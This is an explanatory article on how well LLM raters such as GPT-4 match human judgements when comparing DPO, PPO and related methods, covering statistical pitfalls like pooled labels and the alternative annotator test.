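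On the DPO summaries, the simple prompt agreed with people more often than the concise prompt did, but its win rate was less accurate and put DPO behind PPO. As the table shows, GPT-4 with the simple prompt rejected DPO when the person chose it in about 20.5% of all comparisons, and chose DPO when the person did not in only 9.5%. With the concise prompt, the figures were 18.5% and 14.5%. The concise prompt led to slightly more disagreements in total, which lowered its agreement rate, but they nearly cancelled out when the win rate was calculated.

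People preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of comparisons. Because the sample was small, the margin of error is 6 or 7 percentage points, so this result is only just distinguishable from a tie. GPT-4 preferred DPO in 47% of comparisons, which could also be a tie. The 11-point gap between people and GPT-4 is harder to attribute to chance, because they judged the same summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main summarisation results, in which DPO beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time and PPO 57%. The choice was reasonable, since that prompt gave DPO a win rate closer to the one from human raters, but it also favoured their method. Even with the concise prompt, GPT-4 overstated DPO's advantage over SFT, which was 22 points in its ratings and 15 in people's. For dialogue, the paper reports GPT-4's ratings but no human ratings.

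### Two newer studies

Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, test a variant of DPO that breaks each answer into a small graph of claims. Their loss rewards answers whose claims support each other and gives less weight to pairs where this analysis is uncertain. Two people rated 200 items for each task, with a further step to settle disagreements. These are the win rates against answers from a strong LLM:

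| Task and rater | DPO | PPO | TUR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, people | 64.7% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Dialogue, LLM rater | 65.5% | 68.5% | 67.9% |
| Summaries, people | 60.5% | 63.7% | 64.1% |
| Summaries, LLM rater | 61.2% | – | 64.8% |

People and the LLM rater ranked the methods in the same order wherever both scored them. But with 200 items, each human win rate has a margin of error of more than 6 points, so the human ratings alone can't establish that TUR-DPO beats DPO. The human and LLM figures differ by less than a point in every case, which is a closer match than is normal for samples of this size.

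The two raters agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.63 to 0.71 depending on the model. Abas and colleagues compared the LLM rater with people using Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs that two raters order the same way minus the share they order differently. Tau ranged from 0.57 for the SFT model to 0.68 for TUR-DPO. If there are no ties, this means the LLM and people ordered about 78% of pairs the same way for the SFT model and 84% for TUR-DPO.

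Abas and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that their training matches human judgement better, but it may also mean that the LLM rater's errors fall unevenly on the methods. Among the disagreements, they found that the LLM rater sometimes rewarded fluent claims with weak support, which people marked down, particularly when the claims concerned obscure names.

Luebbers tested existing methods on the narrow task of paraphrasing a sentence using one specified kind of change, such as swapping in a synonym or altering the punctuation. The SFT model was Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on a collection of paraphrases. Luebbers then trained it with DPO or IPO on only 333 human-ranked examples. The raters judged 260 sets of four paraphrases, one each from the original, SFT, DPO and IPO models.

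The raters put DPO's paraphrase first in 40% of sets and SFT's in 33%. With 260 sets, chance could easily produce a 7-point lead. A figure caption in the same paper gives DPO 49%, which would be a much more convincing 16-point lead, so the conclusion depends on which number is right. The paper reports an extremely small p-value, but the test covers all four models, including the original Llama, which came first in only 6% of sets, so the result is little evidence of a difference between DPO and SFT.

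Paraphrases from DPO made the requested change correctly 57% of the time, compared with 54% for SFT and 52% for IPO. These gaps are also small enough to be noise. Luebbers compared people's rankings with ROUGE and BLEU, two scores based on word overlap, and found correlations below 0.3. In one example, an invalid paraphrase scored well because it shared many words with the reference. The study didn't include an LLM rater, so we can't tell whether one would have matched people's rankings better than these scores did.

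### The same agreement can give a different ranking

DSArena has current models and far more votes, but it compares data-analysis agents rather than models that differ in their preference training. Each user supplied a dataset and a question, received two complete reports from different models and chose the better one. Sun and colleagues collected 2,038 votes on 12 models over four months, then had three LLM raters judge 500 of the comparisons.

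| LLM rater | Same choice as the user | Correlation with users' ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.64 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.46 |

The three raters matched users almost equally often, and about as often as GPT-4 matched people on the DPO summaries in 2023. They differed more in how they ranked the models. With 12 models, a rank correlation of 0.64 means that a model's position typically differs by about three places between the two rankings, and 0.46 means nearly four. Two random rankings would typically differ by about five.

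Some of this is noise, because each model appeared in only about 83 of the 500 comparisons on average. A second group of users voting on the same reports would not have reproduced the first group's ranking exactly either, but the data can't show how closely the two would have matched, because only one person voted on each comparison.

The disagreements followed a pattern. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% on average for the LLM raters. Users also had a stronger preference for reports with more pages. The LLM raters gave more weight to how much work the agent had done, choosing the analysis with more tool calls 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.6% for users. A model's ranking can therefore depend on whether users or LLM raters judge it.

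In Abas and colleagues' study, by contrast, people and the LLM rater ranked the methods alike, although they also disagreed on a fair number of items. An agreement rate does little to distinguish the two situations, which is another reason to check the LLM rater against people on each method separately.

### When people are wrong

LLM raters can differ from human votes without being wrong. In 37 of the DSArena comparisons, the LLM raters agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report 40.5% of the time, compared with 67.6% to 78.4% for the LLM raters. In one case, a user preferred a survival analysis with better charts, but two of the LLM raters favoured the other report because it handled incomplete follow-up data properly and did not treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

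This comparison is biased towards the LLM raters, since they also decided which report was more correct. The 40.5% is 15 choices out of 37, so users may have been split. Still, the survival example describes a real statistical mistake that a user without training in statistics could easily miss. Users cited greater accuracy in 48% of votes with a stated reason, but they may not have been able to verify it.

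People and LLM raters can also make the same mistake. In a dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO's replies with those that crowdworkers had preferred in Anthropic's dataset. For the prompt "what is 7 plus 2", the crowdworkers' preferred reply was "11". DPO's reply gave the right answer, nine, but then rambled about an invented way of memorising numbers. GPT-4 chose "11" and described it as accurate.

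In another example, about how the United States entered the Second World War, GPT-4 again praised the accuracy of the reply the crowdworker had chosen. That reply puts the attack on Pearl Harbor a month before the country officially entered the war, but Congress declared war the day after the attack. DPO's reply was worse because it included made-up alliances, so GPT-4 picked the better reply for a partly wrong reason.

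The crowdworkers may have had even worse replies to choose from, but the errors are now in the dataset. A study that measures only agreement with people would count GPT-4's choice of "11" in its favour.

### How pooled labels flatter an LLM rater

When several people rate an item, researchers often combine their ratings into one label, such as the majority vote or the median, and measure how well the LLM rater matches it. They may then compare that figure with the agreement between individual people, which is unfair because a combined label is less noisy than one person's rating.

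If each person makes the right choice 80% of the time, independently of the others, two people will agree on 68% of items. The majority of three people is right about 90% of the time, so an LLM rater that is also right 80% of the time will match the majority on 74% of items. Comparing these two agreement rates makes the LLM look 6 points better than a person, although both are equally accurate.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in three software engineering datasets. They introduced a fairer baseline that compares each person with the median of the others. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for ratings of code readability and of commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes. Contested messages are those on which the six raters' scores were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4.

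| What people rated | People with each other | LLM rater with the median | One person with the median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well messages describe the change | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| How well messages explain the reason for it | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| The same, contested messages only | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

GPT-4, the LLM rater, seems to do better than people on the reasons for a change (0.75 to 0.69), but it falls slightly behind against the fairer baseline. Its lead on contested messages shrinks from 0.23 to 0.06 and is no longer statistically significant. The readability gap also reverses in people's favour, but with only 124 pieces of code, this could be due to chance.

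Looking only at contested items creates another problem, because it favours any rater outside the panel. These items are chosen because the panel's members disagreed on them, so those members are bound to agree poorly with each other. He and colleagues demonstrated this with summaries of code, on which GPT-4 Turbo appeared to beat people by a wide margin in the contested cases. When they put a person in the LLM rater's place and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested, that person also appeared to beat the panel, and by more than GPT-4 Turbo did under the same conditions.

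The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 still agreed with the human raters less than the held-out person did on every criterion when He and colleagues counted all the items. Ambiguous items do not fully explain this gap, because even when all three people gave a code summary the same score for covering the right content, the models' alpha with that score was only 0.52 to 0.68.

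He and colleagues propose a single score that compares the LLM rater with individual people and gives most weight to items on which people agree. A score of 0 means the LLM agrees with people only as well as random rating would, and 1 means it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.79 and the older GPT-4 scored 0.75 when rating how well commit messages describe a change. GPT-4 scored higher, 0.87 to 0.76, when rating how well the messages explain the reason for the change.

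These tasks involve scores for short technical texts, so the effect may differ in size for choices between chat answers. But the same arithmetic applies whenever a paper compares an LLM rater's agreement with a majority vote against two people's agreement with each other.

### The alternative annotator test

Researchers have long reported agreement without a rule for how much is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, supply one. Their test asks whether the LLM rater represents a group of people as well as a member of that group does. It works as follows:

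1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the LLM rater labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher works out what share of the other people gave the same label as that person, and what share gave the same label as the LLM rater.
3. The researcher counts how often the LLM rater matched the others at least as well as the person did, and how often the person matched them at least as well as the LLM rater did. Ties count for both.
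4. A t-test checks whether the LLM rater's share of items is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of LLM labels.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The LLM rater passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three people choose between answers A and B, and vote A, A and B. The LLM rater chooses A. Compared with the third person, the LLM rater does better on this item, because it agrees with both of the other people and the third person agrees with neither. Compared with the first person, it ties, because each of them agrees with one of the other two people.

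Suppose that, over 50 items, the LLM rater does better than one person on 6, worse on 5 and the same on 39. The LLM rater then does at least as well as the person on 45 items (90%), and the person does at least as well as the LLM rater on 44 (88%). With an allowance of ε = 0.15, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.007, so the LLM rater wins. With no allowance (ε = 0), the p-value would be about 0.38, and the LLM rater would not win.

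Real results can be just as close. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a paper on interpreting language model neurons, used the test on an LLM rater that chose between descriptions. Three graduate students labelled 50 items, and the paper set ε to 0.15. The average shares were 89.7% for the LLM rater and 88.5% for the students, and the LLM rater won against all three.

With an allowance of ε = 0.15 and enough items, an LLM rater could do worse than a person on 20% of the items, better on only 6%, and still win the comparison. A developer choosing between two loss functions whose win rates differ by 2 points needs a stricter standard.

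Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs with four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and at least one combination of LLM and technique passed on nine of them. With so many combinations, a few might pass by luck, so a pass is most convincing when the researcher chose the LLM and prompt in advance.

The test also can't detect a mistake that the LLM rater shares with people. If most of the panel had preferred "11" as the sum of 7 and 2, choosing "11" would have improved the LLM rater's result. An LLM rater that favours one method's style could also pass if the researcher tested it on answers from several methods together instead of testing each method separately.

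### When each person labels only a few items

The original test requires the same people to label every item. That is often impractical for preference data, where many people may each contribute only a few judgements. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data. Of its 20 datasets, 11 did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests.

Their version doesn't require a record of who gave which label. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the items, with replacement, and takes at least three human labels for each. Each time, it calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one human label per item with the LLM rater's, and calculates alpha again. The LLM rater passes if agreement falls by no more than a small amount in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

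The test permits a larger drop in alpha when people disagree more to begin with. At the default setting with three labels per item, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may grow by a tenth. If people's alpha is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may fall by up to 0.06. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when people's alpha is below 0.2, because there is then too little shared judgement to preserve.

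Across 18 LLMs, 35% of the 201 pairings of an LLM with a dataset passed under the default prompt. Choosing the best of five prompting techniques for each pairing raised this to 47%, although some of the increase may come from having more attempts. Success depended mainly on the task. In many passing pairings, the LLM rater's labels even increased agreement, and about 100 items were often enough to reach a verdict.

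An LLM rater can pass this version of the test while representing some people badly, because the labels come from the whole pool. For example, if a minority of users dislike long answers, the test may not detect that the LLM rater ignores their preference. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group when representing each one matters.

Neither version of the test would work on most of the human ratings of preference-tuned models, because both need at least three human labels per item. Rafailov and colleagues collected at most two for each comparison, Abas and colleagues and Luebbers each used two raters, and DSArena has one vote per comparison. The RSO study collected three labels per task, so its data would suit the newer test if an LLM rater also chose among the same three answers.
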